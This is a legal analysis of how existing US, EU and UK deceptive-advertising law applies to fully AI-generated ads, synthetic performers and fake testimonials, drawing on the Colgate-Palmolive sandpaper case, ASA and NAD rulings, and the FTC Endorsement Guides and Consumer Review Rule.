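# Regulating fully synthetic advertising under existing deceptive-practices law

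## What fully synthetic advertising is and which laws already cover it

In fully synthetic advertising, AI generates everything the audience sees and hears, including the words, images, voices and people. For example, a thirty-second video might show a woman in a kitchen recommending a face cream. AI generated the woman and the kitchen, and a language model wrote her lines. She is a *synthetic performer*, a generated figure who looks real but depicts no identifiable person. The same campaign may contain thousands of versions of the video, called *variants*, with different faces, opening lines and selling points.

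Most of the law that governs fully synthetic ads is older than the technology. The American ban on deceptive commercial practices dates from 1938, and the European Union's general directive on unfair selling dates from 2005. Both apply whatever tools the advertiser uses, so a false claim about a face cream is as unlawful in a generated video as in a newspaper. It is less clear how well these rules and the people who enforce them can handle ads that cost very little to make and can differ from one viewer to the next. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one in 11 of the ad files that 509 brands ran on Facebook and Instagram contained AI media of some kind.

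### Where the boundaries lie

"AI media of some kind" includes a lot of ordinary editing. Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a guide for developers, covers tools that reword an advertiser's text, extend the edges of a picture or generate a new background for it. These tools alter an ad that a person has already made, and they can introduce errors. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI confirmed that Meta had automatically enrolled it in an image-modification tool. An ad with a distorted bicycle then ran on Instagram for about a week without REI's knowledge, according to PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026). Anyone who has the original of an edited ad can see what the software changed, but a fully synthetic ad has no original to compare it with.

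Some ads are hard to classify as fully synthetic or not, such as one in which a generated presenter stands beside a real photograph of the product. The classification makes little legal difference, because the general laws apply according to what an ad conveys to its audience, regardless of how it was made.

Ordinary targeted advertising also differs from fully synthetic advertising. The advertiser makes one or a few ads, and a platform's software decides who sees them. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, a 2025 on-stage interview, Meta's chief executive recalled that businesses used to ask Facebook to reach, for example, women between 18 and 28 in a particular city. Meta now encourages advertisers to treat such preferences as hints and let its AI find the buyers. Generative AI extends this automation from choosing the audience to creating the ad.

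*Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) defines a deepfake as an AI-made recording or picture, realistic enough to fool people, in which a real person seems to say or do things they never did, and describes how scam ads use deepfakes to borrow a celebrity's face. An ad built on such a likeness (a *digital replica*) may be just as artificial as the face-cream video, but it has an additional victim, the celebrity, who can notice the ad, complain, and sue in her own name. When the face belongs to nobody, only buyers, competitors and regulators are left to object.

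Finally, an advertiser may exaggerate how much AI is in the product, which lawyers call AI washing. The ad itself may be made entirely by people. The FTC targeted Click Profit, for example, which offered an online business opportunity whose "automated, AI-powered system" would supposedly earn buyers thousands of dollars a month. *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, counts 13 FTC actions of this type. Because these actions concern claims about AI, they are weak evidence of how the agency would handle an ad whose whole cast is artificial.

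### How one is made

Production starts with a brief, which can be very short. Zuckerberg's stated goal is for a business to name its objective, say what it will pay for each result and connect its bank account, without having to supply an ad. A language model writes a script from the brief, image and video models produce the setting and the performer, and a speech model voices the lines. Changing any one of these gives a new variant, so ten scripts, ten performers, ten settings and four languages make 4,000 ads. Zuckerberg used the same figure when he spoke of generating "4,000 different versions of your creative" (the content of an ad) and testing them to find the best.

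Choosing among so many candidates is the hard part. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta has deployed to do this for text such as ad copy. It starts with an ad that a person wrote. A language model writes five variants, and a second model ranks them. The language model then receives the ranking and writes five more, and the second model ranks all ten. Many such runs go on in parallel, and the top variant from each goes to human reviewers.

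The ranking model learns from past randomised tests in which rival ads ran against each other in the same campaign. Suppose ad $H$ did better than ad $L$ in one of those tests, and $M$ is a third ad from the same test that serves as a reference point. The model estimates the chance that $H$ beats $L$ as

$$P(H \succ L \mid M) = \sigma\big(s(H;M) - s(L;M)\big),$$

where $s$ is a score that the model learns and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference between scores into a number between 0 and 1.

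These predictions are poor at picking a winner. In the main field test, the ad that the model scored highest finished 43rd out of 50. So the system uses the model only to draw up a shortlist, then uses the public's responses to choose among those ads. Each ad on the shortlist first gets an equal share of the traffic. After that, in every new batch, an ad's share equals the current estimated probability that it is the best one (Thompson sampling). Traffic therefore shifts from weaker ads to stronger ones while the campaign runs.

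The main test set 40 AI-refined ads against 10 by human writers. The best AI-refined ad got 45.1% more engagement than the best human one, and the top six were all AI-refined. Two further tests gave lifts of 46.7% and 36.2%. But the comparison is between the best of forty and the best of ten, and the larger group would tend to contain the top performer even if the two were equally good. With no difference in quality, the top six would all come from the forty about one time in four. This hardly matters to an advertiser, because AI generation is cheap enough to try forty ads where a human team would try ten.

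What matters more for the law is the quantity that the system maximises:

$$\mu(x,y) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x, y].$$

This is the expected engagement with ad $y$ in context $x$ (the audience, channel and timing), where $r$ is 1 if the viewer opens or clicks and 0 otherwise. It doesn't measure whether the ad is true. If a misleading variant draws more clicks than an honest one, the test shows it to more viewers, even if nobody intended to mislead. The safeguard in this system was filtering and human review before launch. People can plausibly review fifty short texts, but reviewing four thousand videos would be much harder.

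Advertising is not quite fully automated from brief to sale. In June 2026 Meta was still testing a tool that combines creative strategy, generation and optimisation. Rijo (2026) reports in *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* that Meta's newest image model, Muse Image, had not yet reached its automated ad product in November. But Meta says more than 8 million advertisers already use its generative tools.

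### What changes

Synthetic ads are cheap to make, and the rest follows from that. Lee and colleagues write that marketers can now produce practically endless variants with little effort, and that traffic to test them on has become the scarce resource. When every ad needed a crew and a cast, the expense gave a firm some reason to have a lawyer read the script first. As the cost per ad falls, that reason weakens and the number of scripts to read grows.

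Advertisers can also tailor variants to the viewer. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) compared ads that a language model wrote to suit particular personality traits with human-written ads for the same traits. When participants saw the ads side by side, the model's ads got 51.14% of the clicks. Among participants who scored high on openness to experience, product ratings were nearly identical, at 4.14 and 4.13. Matching human copywriters is enough to matter, because no firm could afford to have them write a separate ad for each personality type for every product it sells. Meta plans to go further. It said in June that the AI in its sales campaigns would use product data such as title, price and description to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer in real time.

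As a result, the advertiser may not know what its ads have said. The agency Brainlabs warned in November 2026 that Meta's AI can improve results while only Meta knows what worked. This is inconvenient for marketing, but it is a more serious problem when the advertiser has to answer for every claim made in its name.

Nobody in a fully synthetic ad has used the product. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes generated personas that post, gather followers and endorse brands the way human creators do, with no person behind the account. An actor in a conventional skin cream commercial may never have tried the cream, but she could have. A synthetic performer has no skin, so she cannot be describing her own experience when she says the cream cleared it up.

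### Who can act in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer. Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Deception, roughly, means a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to the purchase. Unfairness is a separate test, so a truthful ad can still be unfair. The test requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

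According to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers, the agency can pursue nearly any person or business in commerce, including one abroad whose conduct is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States. The exceptions include banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers. Genuine non-profits are also mostly exempt, because the FTC Act defines a corporation as a body that operates for its own or its members' profit. None of these exceptions covers ad agencies, influencers or companies that sell generation software.

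The FTC can demand documents and written answers before it files a case. It can then bring a complaint before its own administrative law judge, with appeal to the full Commission and on to a federal court of appeals, or it can ask a federal district court for an injunction. It can also write a rule against a practice, but it must have reason to believe the practice is prevalent and must offer hearings with some cross-examination, which makes rulemaking slow. Consumers and competitors cannot sue under Section 5, so its enforcement depends heavily on which cases the FTC chooses to pursue. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the White House's AI Action Plan aims to limit enforcement theories that may impede AI innovation while preserving the agency's authority over deception. A case about a false claim in a synthetic ad fits that policy, but a novel unfairness case against the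 maker of the tool probably does not.

Virtually every state has its own consumer-protection statute, which its attorney general enforces. Many of these statutes also let consumers sue, often as a class. ArentFox Schiff's *Advertising Law Compliance in 2026* (2026) describes a wave of such class actions in the first half of 2025 against Celsius, Shein, Revolve, Alo Yoga and individual influencers over undisclosed paid endorsements. TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank, points out in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) that Section 5 does not expressly preempt state law, and that state rules on deceptive practices stand unless they conflict with federal law so directly that both cannot apply. States can therefore go further than the FTC, and New York has done so with a law on synthetic performers that took effect in June 2026.

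Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets a company sue a competitor over a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising if the statement tends to deceive a substantial part of the audience, is material, and is likely to injure the plaintiff. If the statement is literally false, the court presumes that it deceived people. If it is only misleading, the plaintiff typically needs a consumer survey to show deception. Troutman Pepper Locke stresses the speed of this route, since a competitor can sue the day after a campaign starts, without waiting for a regulator, and can seek a preliminary injunction to stop the campaign before trial. Only businesses with a commercial injury can sue under section 43(a), so deceived buyers have to look to state law.

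Much of the everyday policing of advertising happens outside government. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body within BBB National Programs, reviews the truth of national advertising. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that NAD closed 143 matters that year, including checks on compliance with earlier decisions. Of these, 106 came from competitors, 34 from NAD's own monitoring, three from public-interest groups and none from consumers. NAD holds claims about AI to the same standards as any other claim, though its AI cases in 2025, like the FTC's, dealt with what products can do. NAD cannot compel compliance, so when the bandage maker ASO did not follow its recommendations about a claim of healing wounds "2x faster", NAD referred the matter to the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration.

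All of this depends on somebody seeing the ad. A competitor's lawyer sees the same television commercial as everyone else, but she may never see an ad variant that a platform assembled for a different kind of person.

### Who can act in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's general law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which forbids misleading and aggressive practices by any trader towards consumers. Each of the 27 member states implements it in national law, and national authorities enforce it. Private parties have more ways to enforce it than they do under Section 5, because member states must let competitors and others with a legitimate interest go to court or to an authority, and since 2022 consumers have had individual remedies too.

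On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the UCPD with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, that would carry over its substance and add nearly twenty new obligations for digital markets. The official reason is harmonisation, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement matters more. The Commission wants to pursue widespread infringements itself, which it can do only under rules that apply directly, without national laws in between. Neither the Parliament nor the Council has yet taken a position, and the new rules would apply only a year after they enter into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds significant advances in the text but leaves open how well it would protect consumers when AI agents or personalised prices are involved.

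In the United Kingdom, the equivalent rules are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which came into force in April 2025, as Lewis Silkin's *The consumer law revolution continues in the EU* (2025) notes. Its ban on unfair practices descends from the UCPD. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide that a trader has broken the ban without first going to court. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a self-regulatory body that the industry funds through a levy, works alongside it. Anyone can complain to the ASA, which makes it more open in practice than NAD. The ASA can have ads withdrawn and refer advertisers who persist to public enforcers, but it cannot impose fines.

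### What remains in question

The EU's 2024 review of its consumer law found the UCPD and two sister directives fit for purpose in principle but becoming less effective against newer practices. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists one of these, personalised targeting that exploits people's vulnerabilities, as a key challenge. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission identified insufficient enforcement, legal uncertainty and diverging national rules as problems.

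Different complaints about synthetic advertising call for different remedies. If a synthetic performer falsely claims that a cream cures eczema, existing law already covers the ad, and someone only has to bring a case. If the claim appears in one of 4,000 variants, and the software shows it to a few hundred people and then drops it, the law covers it in principle, but perhaps nobody who could act will ever find it. If the ad makes no false claim but uses the wording that works best on a lonely or anxious viewer, it is not clear that the law covers it at all. For each part of advertising law, the question is which of these situations a given problem falls into.

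## When an AI-made picture or claim is deceptive

Pictures are harder to judge than sentences because they rarely contain explicit claims, and a generated picture shows a scene that never took place. American law applies the same test to both. The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), a letter to Congress, set out this test by condensing several decades of agency and court decisions. It requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and that is material.

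### The American test

Representations can be express or implied. An express claim states its meaning directly, as in "Removes red wine in one wash." An implied claim is one the audience infers. The label on Listerine mouthwash once had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line recommending the product for colds and sore throats. The FTC found that buyers would infer from the two lines together that Listerine could prevent or cure a cold. When the meaning is plain from the ad itself, the agency can rely on its own reading. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as expert opinion or a *copy test*, a controlled survey of what viewers understand an ad to mean.

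An implied claim can be false even though every word in the ad is true. PrettyBoy, an American skincare brand for men, advertised a "100/100" health score from Yuka, an app that scans product labels. The score was genuine, but it reflected only whether the product contained certain parabens or a certain UV filter. *No Substitute for Substance* (Wolin and Desai, 2026) reports that the National Advertising Division (NAD) concluded that most shoppers, who don't know how Yuka works, would read the score as a broader promise about performance, and recommended that the brand explain the basis of the score.

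The FTC judges an ad by its *net impression*, the message it conveys as a whole. A 1963 appeals court decision described this as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because many readers stop at the headline, and a careful script does not correct a false picture. In 1982 another appeals court pointed out that if the agency had to ignore images, crafty advertisers could use them to deceive.

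Leaving out a fact is deceptive only when it leaves buyers with a false belief that the ad or the sale created. A dealer who offers a late-model used car at close to list price leads buyers to assume that it has had no unusually hard use, so he must tell them if it has. But the FTC does not expect advertisers to volunteer every fact that buyers would find useful.

An ad only has to be likely to mislead, so the agency does not need to find anyone who was actually misled. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers understand it that way. The law does not cover unreasonable interpretations held by only a few people, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

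Finally, the false point must be *material*, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding the product. The FTC presumes this for express claims, and for claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics. It does not ask whether buyers' preferences are sensible. Obvious exaggeration, or puffery, is usually harmless because nobody takes it seriously. A seller of television antennas argued that "electronic miracle" was puffery, but the defence failed because his other claims were so inflated that buyers might well have believed the phrase.

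Advertisers must also have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, a duty called *substantiation*. The FTC derives this duty from the deception test. People who hear an objective claim assume that the advertiser has grounds for it, so they are misled if there are none, even if the claim is true. The FTC's 1984 statement on substantiation lists factors that determine how much evidence is enough, including the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of obtaining proof and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. If an ad says "tests prove", the advertiser must have those tests. If a language model writes that a cream reduced redness by 40% in a trial, and nobody at the company has seen such a trial, the ad is deceptive as soon as it runs, even if the figure happens to be right.

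An ad can be deceptive whatever the advertiser meant, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that the software invented the claim. Intent still helps the enforcer. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the advertiser intended it, and it infers that an implied claim is material if the advertiser intended to make it. If a model composed the ad and no person chose the implication, the agency may lose both the presumption and the inference. The advertiser's test results could make up for this, because software that selects variants by their clicks, like the Meta system that Lee and colleagues describe, records which messages changed what people did.

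### The European test

Under Article 6 of the EU's UCPD, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer in any way, including through its overall presentation, even when the information is correct. It must also be likely to lead that consumer to make a decision about the product that they would not otherwise make. These two conditions roughly correspond to net impression and materiality in American law. Article 7 forbids a trader to omit, hide or obscure material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Under Article 11, courts can stop a misleading practice without proof of intention or negligence. Article 12 lets them require evidence for factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader produces none.

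Article 6 applies only to false impressions about listed subjects, such as the product, its price, the trader and the buyer's rights. The list includes the results expected from using a product and the results of tests on it, so it plainly covers a faked demonstration. It does not include how the trader made the ad, so a viewer's mistaken belief that a kitchen in a commercial was real is not enough for Article 6. Anyone who argues that European law already requires advertisers to disclose AI therefore has to show, under Article 7, that consumers need that information.

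### The sandpaper case

In late 1959 Colgate-Palmolive ran three one-minute television commercials for a shaving cream called Rapid Shave. In one, the football player Frank Gifford pulls off a sandpaper mask and rubs his beard. A hand spreads the cream on what the announcer calls "tough, dry sandpaper", which was actually a sheet of plexiglass with sand on it, and a razor clears a strip in a single pass. A split screen then shows Gifford shaving next to the supposed sandpaper, as if the cream did the same for both.

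In the FTC's *In the Matter of Colgate-Palmolive Company et al* (1961), the defence argued that real sandpaper looks like plain coloured paper on television, that a minute was too short to soak it, and that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper that had soaked for long enough. The agency's hearing examiner accepted this and dismissed the complaint on the ground of "harmless exaggeration or puffing". The Commissioners reversed him, finding that coarse sandpaper could not be shaved after one to three minutes under the cream, and that no sample of that grade had come clean even after soaking for up to an hour.

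The Commissioners also held that the commercials would have been deceptive even if the claim had been true, because the company had offered viewers a test to see for themselves and no such test was taking place. They compared the commercials to an ad for a slimming remedy with faked before-and-after photographs, where the advertiser could not argue in its defence that the remedy works.

The company and its agency, Ted Bates, appealed. In *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1962), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit agreed that the performance claim was false but rejected the broader principle. Some products film badly: ice cream melts under studio lights, and iced tea loses its colour on camera. Judge Aldrich imagined a dairy whose cream would look richer on screen than it was. If the dairy filmed a substitute that showed the true colour, its ad would be accurate,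 yet the FTC's rule would prohibit it. He wrote that viewers respond to what they see, and that a buyer who receives exactly what he saw has suffered no material deceit.

The FTC then narrowed its order to tests, experiments and demonstrations that an ad presents as actual proof while using an undisclosed prop in place of the real thing. The First Circuit set aside that order too, but the Supreme Court sided with the agency in *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965). The majority held that giving viewers the false impression that they are seeing an actual test that proves a claim is a material deceptive practice, and that misrepresenting any fact violates Section 5 if it materially induces people to buy.

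Chief Justice Warren's opinion identified three messages in the commercials: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed it, and that the viewer was watching this experiment. The third was false even if the cream could shave sandpaper. The opinion still allows props that aren't offered as proof, so a commercial may show happy actors eating mashed potato that looks like ice cream. But if the advertiser invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture and full colour for themselves, the potato is false proof. Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, dissented on the use of props, arguing that an advertiser whose claim is true should be largely free to choose how to present it.

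### Generated props and generated proof

Everything in a fully synthetic ad is a mock-up, so Warren's distinction applies to each thing on the screen. Suppose a generated video shows detergent falling on a wine stain, and the stain fades while a voice says "watch". No shirt, stain or detergent existed. The video is deceptive even if the detergent works exactly as shown, for the same reason the plexiglass was. A clear notice during the demonstration that it is a simulation should cure the false proof, because the Court condemned *undisclosed* mock-ups. The notice would not cure a false claim about stains, so the advertiser would still need tests showing that the detergent removes wine at that speed from that fabric.

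Before-and-after pictures of skin raise the same problem, and NAD treats them as performance claims even when they are ordinary photographs. PrettyBoy's pictures showed less redness from eczema, fewer fine lines and smaller bags under the eyes. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends PrettyBoy Modify or Discontinue Certain Skincare Claims* (2026), such pictures need evidence representative of what buyers can expect, and the eczema claims need competent and reliable scientific evidence. PrettyBoy offered a consumer survey and a seal from the National Eczema Association. NAD rejected the survey because users' own reports are not scientific evidence and its method was flawed, and rejected the seal because the company did not disclose how the association had tested the products. NAD's decision did not depend on whether AI had made the pictures, and PrettyBoy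 agreed to drop them.

The test behind the pictures must also be sound. According to BBB National Programs' *NAD Digest 2025 Cosmetics* (2025), the skincare company SolaWave relied on a 30-day home trial that let participants keep using other anti-ageing products, and NAD recommended that the company discontinue its before-and-after photos. In its *Glow Up LLC* ruling, the ASA also required evidence about the footage itself. It found the ads misleading because it had seen no evidence that the footage was genuine, used the same models before and after, or showed typical results. A generated pair of faces cannot be genuine in this sense, because no cream produced the second face. At most, an advertiser could openly present the pair as an illustration of an average result found in a proper trial.

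In a clothing ad, the generated model is only a prop, but buyers rely on the picture of the garment for its colour, its thickness and the way the fabric hangs. Image software can draw a convincing jumper without any information about how the real one hangs. Aldrich's reasoning protects an advertiser only if the buyer gets what she saw. In March 2026 the ASA (2026) upheld a complaint about a YouTube ad from Charmfay Shop, which showed a model in a chunky hooded jumper with the words "Brave the cold in Viking knit". The complainant said that the garment supplied was not knitwear and did not resemble the picture. That complaint would be equally valid whether the image was generated or photographed.

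Warren's ice cream is a closer match for a generated burger. If the burger on screen has the size, filling and colour of the one the restaurant serves, the customer gets what she expected. If it is twice as thick, the ad misrepresents the food. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* describes an FTC investigation in the late 1960s of a soup ad in which marbles at the bottom of the bowl might have misled viewers about how many vegetables the soup contained. The agency is unlikely to spend much effort on burgers, though, because under its 1983 policy it hesitates to act over products that are cheap, easy to judge and frequently bought, since their sellers depend on repeat customers.

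An AI-generated family eating soup in an AI-generated kitchen is the clearest example of a prop rather than a deceptive claim. Actors have always played families in commercials, and people don't buy soup because they believe the family is real. The answer changes if a family member describes what the product did for her, because the rules on testimonials then apply, or if the ad is selling the kitchen.

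Background images can also support a claim about the product. In November 2024, the online shop Henry's Boots advertised a closing-down sale in Britain. Its website showed a man working on shoes, and the ad described three decades of craftsmanship and an imminent farewell. The ASA thought that an image of the man in his workshop appeared to be AI-generated, and it understood that "Henry" was not a real person (Osborne Clarke, 2025). The seller did not reply, and the ASA upheld all four of its challenges, having seen no evidence that Henry made the boots by hand or that any workshop was closing. A picture of a craftsman might be mere decoration in an ad for factory-made boots, but here it was the main reason to believe that the boots were handmade.

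Event tickets are riskier for buyers, who pay before they can compare the event with the picture. In February 2024 families paid up to £35 a ticket for Willy's Chocolate Experience in Glasgow. The organisers had advertised a lavish candy world with AI-generated pictures, but visitors found a sparsely decorated warehouse. An event's attractions are its central characteristic. The FTC presumes that claims about central characteristics are material, and the UCPD treats the main characteristics of a service in the same way. Labelling the pictures "AI-generated" would not have solved the problem, because parents could still have expected the attractions to be there.

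### Whether artificial origin must always be disclosed

In all these examples, the deception concerns the product or the proof. Some people think that the artificial origin of an ad is deceptive in itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Realistic footage conveys that a camera recorded real people and things.
2. In a fully synthetic ad this is false, and ordinary viewers cannot tell.
3. Many consumers care whether what they see is real, and the law takes their preferences as given.
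4. The ad's artificial origin is therefore a material fact, and every ad that hides it is deceptive.

Colgate-Palmolive gives some support to the idea that realistic footage carries an implied claim, because the Court accepted that viewers believed they were watching a real experiment. But the announcer had told them so. Viewers of a commercial with a plot already know that the people in it are acting, and they probably don't form any belief about whether a kitchen shown in it exists. The FTC does not always assume that consumers hold such beliefs. In 1976 it dismissed a complaint against a company that sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska. The agency's lawyers argued that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand, but had no evidence of this, and the Commissioners refused to infer it from looking at the goods.

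The claim that viewers cannot detect good synthetic footage is easier to accept, but it does not establish a duty to disclose. In *FTC Regulations on AI Promotional Advertising of Live Events*, Daniels argues that a promoter who advertises a concert with an AI version of the performer must disclose it because fans will not notice the substitution. She would also need to show that fans would act differently if they knew. This is easy to show for a performer's likeness, because fans may take the video as a personal invitation from the artist, but much harder for an AI-generated stranger holding a bowl of soup.

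The appeal to consumers' preferences is the best part of the argument. The FTC does not require a preference to be objectively justified, and its 1983 statement cites a legal treatise according to which buyers reasonably care about "more-or-less sentimental considerations". An advertiser therefore cannot simply answer that a generated kitchen sells soup as well as a real one. But under the same statement, differences between products are not material if they are unlikely to affect choices, and the agency takes special care to confirm materiality when a claim is only implied. Somebody would have to produce evidence, such as a reliable survey, that buyers would choose differently if they knew the image was generated. Such evidence might well exist for a hotel or a handmade ring but not for soup.

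The deception test applies ad by ad, so it supports a duty to disclose in some ads but not in all of them. It could support a rule for a whole technology only if viewers reacted to that technology the same way in every ad. A general duty needs another basis, such as unfairness. The FTC relied on unfairness when it required insulation sellers to disclose a standard measure of performance, because buyers had no common measure to protect themselves with. Legislators can also require a label directly, as New York has done for synthetic performers.

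### Judging an ad by its effect

British regulators consider only whether the ad's effect is misleading. In *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, the ASA notes that UK law has no blanket duty to disclose AI and gives advertisers two questions to ask. Is the audience likely to be misled if the ad doesn't disclose the use of AI? If so, would the disclosure clarify the ad's message or contradict it? The ASA points out that advertisers have retouched pictures for years without always having to say so, and that AI often does what actors, animators or photographers could have done at greater cost. It accepts that disclosure can help, for example by making clear that an influencer is AI-generated or that a deepfake is a joke. Labelling a generated image that exaggerates a cosmetic's results would not help, because the results shown would still be false.

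An ad can be misleading whether or not its footage is AI-generated, as the ASA's ruling on a toy dog shows. A Meta ad for a robot puppy from WiggyDog, seen in January 2026, showed puppies climbing out of a toy box and licking someone's hand, while a voice said that the toy had "completely fooled" a vet. Twenty-two people complained. The ASA (2026) described the footage as showing "real and/or AI-generated puppies" and did not decide which. Either way, the footage gave the impression of a toy that looked and moved like a real dog, and the company had no evidence that the toy did. Wiggin's *AI robotic dog ad ruled misleading* (2026) concludes that an AI label would not have saved the ad. STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled* reports that ITV News found AI videos promoting a number of other products that looked very different when they arrived.

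Industry bodies largely agree with the ASA. According to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *ICC Releases Guidance About the Use of AI in Advertising*, the International Chamber of Commerce holds that using generative AI does not by itself require disclosure. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) recommends basing decisions about disclosure on risk. Two other British trade bodies go a little further and have asked their members since 2023 to be open about AI where it features prominently and is unlikely to be obvious. All these bodies represent businesses that would have to carry the labels, so their agreement is weak evidence. The better reason to accept their reading is that the legal tests in Europe and the United States depend on what consumers come to believe and do.

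DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a policy that the FTC proposed in July 2026 on AI systems that distort their answers for undisclosed purposes. Under that policy, a company could avoid deception by disclosing what it does, but only if the disclosure were clear enough to change what consumers expect. If the FTC held synthetic ads to the same standard, a small "AI-generated" tag under an exaggerated picture of stain removal would not meet it.

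The law remains unsettled for the many ads that fall between obvious fantasy and explicit product claims, such as a realistic generated scene in which people use a vacuum cleaner and nobody says how well it works. Loeb & Loeb finds no American case directly on point. Its closest precedents, apart from the sandpaper case, are several NAD decisions on mascara ads, in which NAD scrutinised the use of lash inserts because viewers took the model's eyelashes as evidence of what the mascara could do. On that reasoning, the generated carpet behind the vacuum cleaner is a claim about suction. The firm advises weighing the risk, including the chance that a regulator, competitor or consumer will focus on the ad, which is far higher for a Super Bowl commercial than for a video deep in a company's website.

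## Endorsements and reviews by people who do not exist

An ad in which an AI-generated woman says a cream cleared up her skin claims both that the cream works and that she exists and has used it. The advertiser needs evidence for the first claim, just as it would if an announcer had made it. The second is false even if the cream works. The FTC explains in its Endorsement Guides when endorsements like hers are deceptive, and since 2024 a separate rule has let the agency seek civil penalties for fake reviews and testimonials.

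### Endorsers and announcers

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The agency treats testimonials as endorsements. An endorser doesn't have to say anything favourable. If a developer pays a student to stream its new video game, the student's apparent enjoyment is enough. The Guides set out how the agency reads Section 5 and carry no penalties of their own.

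Under the FTC's 2023 wording, an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *FTC Finalizes Updated Guidance for Influencer and Consumer Review Programs*, this wording covers virtual influencers, so brands that use them must disclose the connection.

Many performers in ads are not endorsers, because an endorsement depends on whose opinion the audience thinks it is hearing. Two shoppers who chat about detergent in a supermarket commercial are obviously fictional, and an unknown announcer who praises a painkiller speaks for the company. In the FTC's most useful example, a well-known actor hosts an infomercial for a home exercise machine. Calling it the most effective machine they have ever tried is an endorsement, even when the actor is reading from a script, but merely explaining who designed it, how long to use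 it each day and what it costs is not an endorsement.

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. Someone the ad presents as a user must have been one when giving the endorsement. An ad that presents people as actual consumers must show actual consumers or clearly disclose that they are not. The advertiser must also disclose any connection with the endorser that the audience would not expect and that might affect its trust in the endorsement. An expert endorser must have the expertise the ad implies and must have examined the product as thoroughly as others with that expertise would.

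A synthetic performer cannot have used a product, so an ad that presents one as a user breaks these principles even if the product works and real customers like it. Colgate-Palmolive's sandpaper commercial had the same defect, because its demonstration would have been false even if the cream had worked.

Openly artificial characters are harder to classify. Suppose a cosmetics brand runs an account for a virtual model, says on her profile that she is AI, and has her praise its lipstick. Followers who understand this know that the brand is praising its own product. But if the brand pays an independent studio that owns the character, followers may think the studio chose the lipstick on its merits. One of the FTC's examples concerns a dog with a large social media following. Although nobody thinks the dog has opinions about brands, if a manufacturer gives the owner a year's worth of dog food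 coupons and asks for a mention, the resulting posts are endorsements. On that reasoning, the studio and the brand would have to disclose the payment.

### The Consumer Review Rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), known as the Consumer Review Rule, took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews or testimonials that materially misrepresent, even by implication, whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's experience was.

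For this purpose, a consumer review is an evaluation on a website, or a section of a website, that collects and displays such evaluations. A star rating counts even without text. A testimonial is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as a customer's own view, so a generated customer in a TikTok ad gives a testimonial. An ordinary comment on a forum such as Reddit is not a review, but it may become a testimonial if the advertiser paid for it.

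The Rule's knowledge requirement depends on what the business did. The text sets no knowledge condition for a business that writes, creates or sells a fake testimonial. A business that buys reviews, or spreads testimonials about its own products, breaks the Rule only if it knew or should have known that they were false. The FTC declined a retail trade association's request to cover only the spreading of reviews that a company actually knew to be fake. An advertiser that generates its own testimonials falls under the text with no knowledge condition. Arguing that the software created the testimonial and the advertiser merely ran the ad would help it little, because a company that never spoke to a customer should know that the customer on screen is invented.

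The FTC Act allows civil penalties only against a business that knew, or in the circumstances can fairly be taken to have known, that the Rule prohibited its conduct.

The Rule has two exceptions for businesses that buy reviews, spread testimonials or obtain reviews from insiders, but neither protects a company that writes its own reviews. One covers general invitations to purchasers to describe their experiences. The other covers merely hosting reviews that consumers have submitted.

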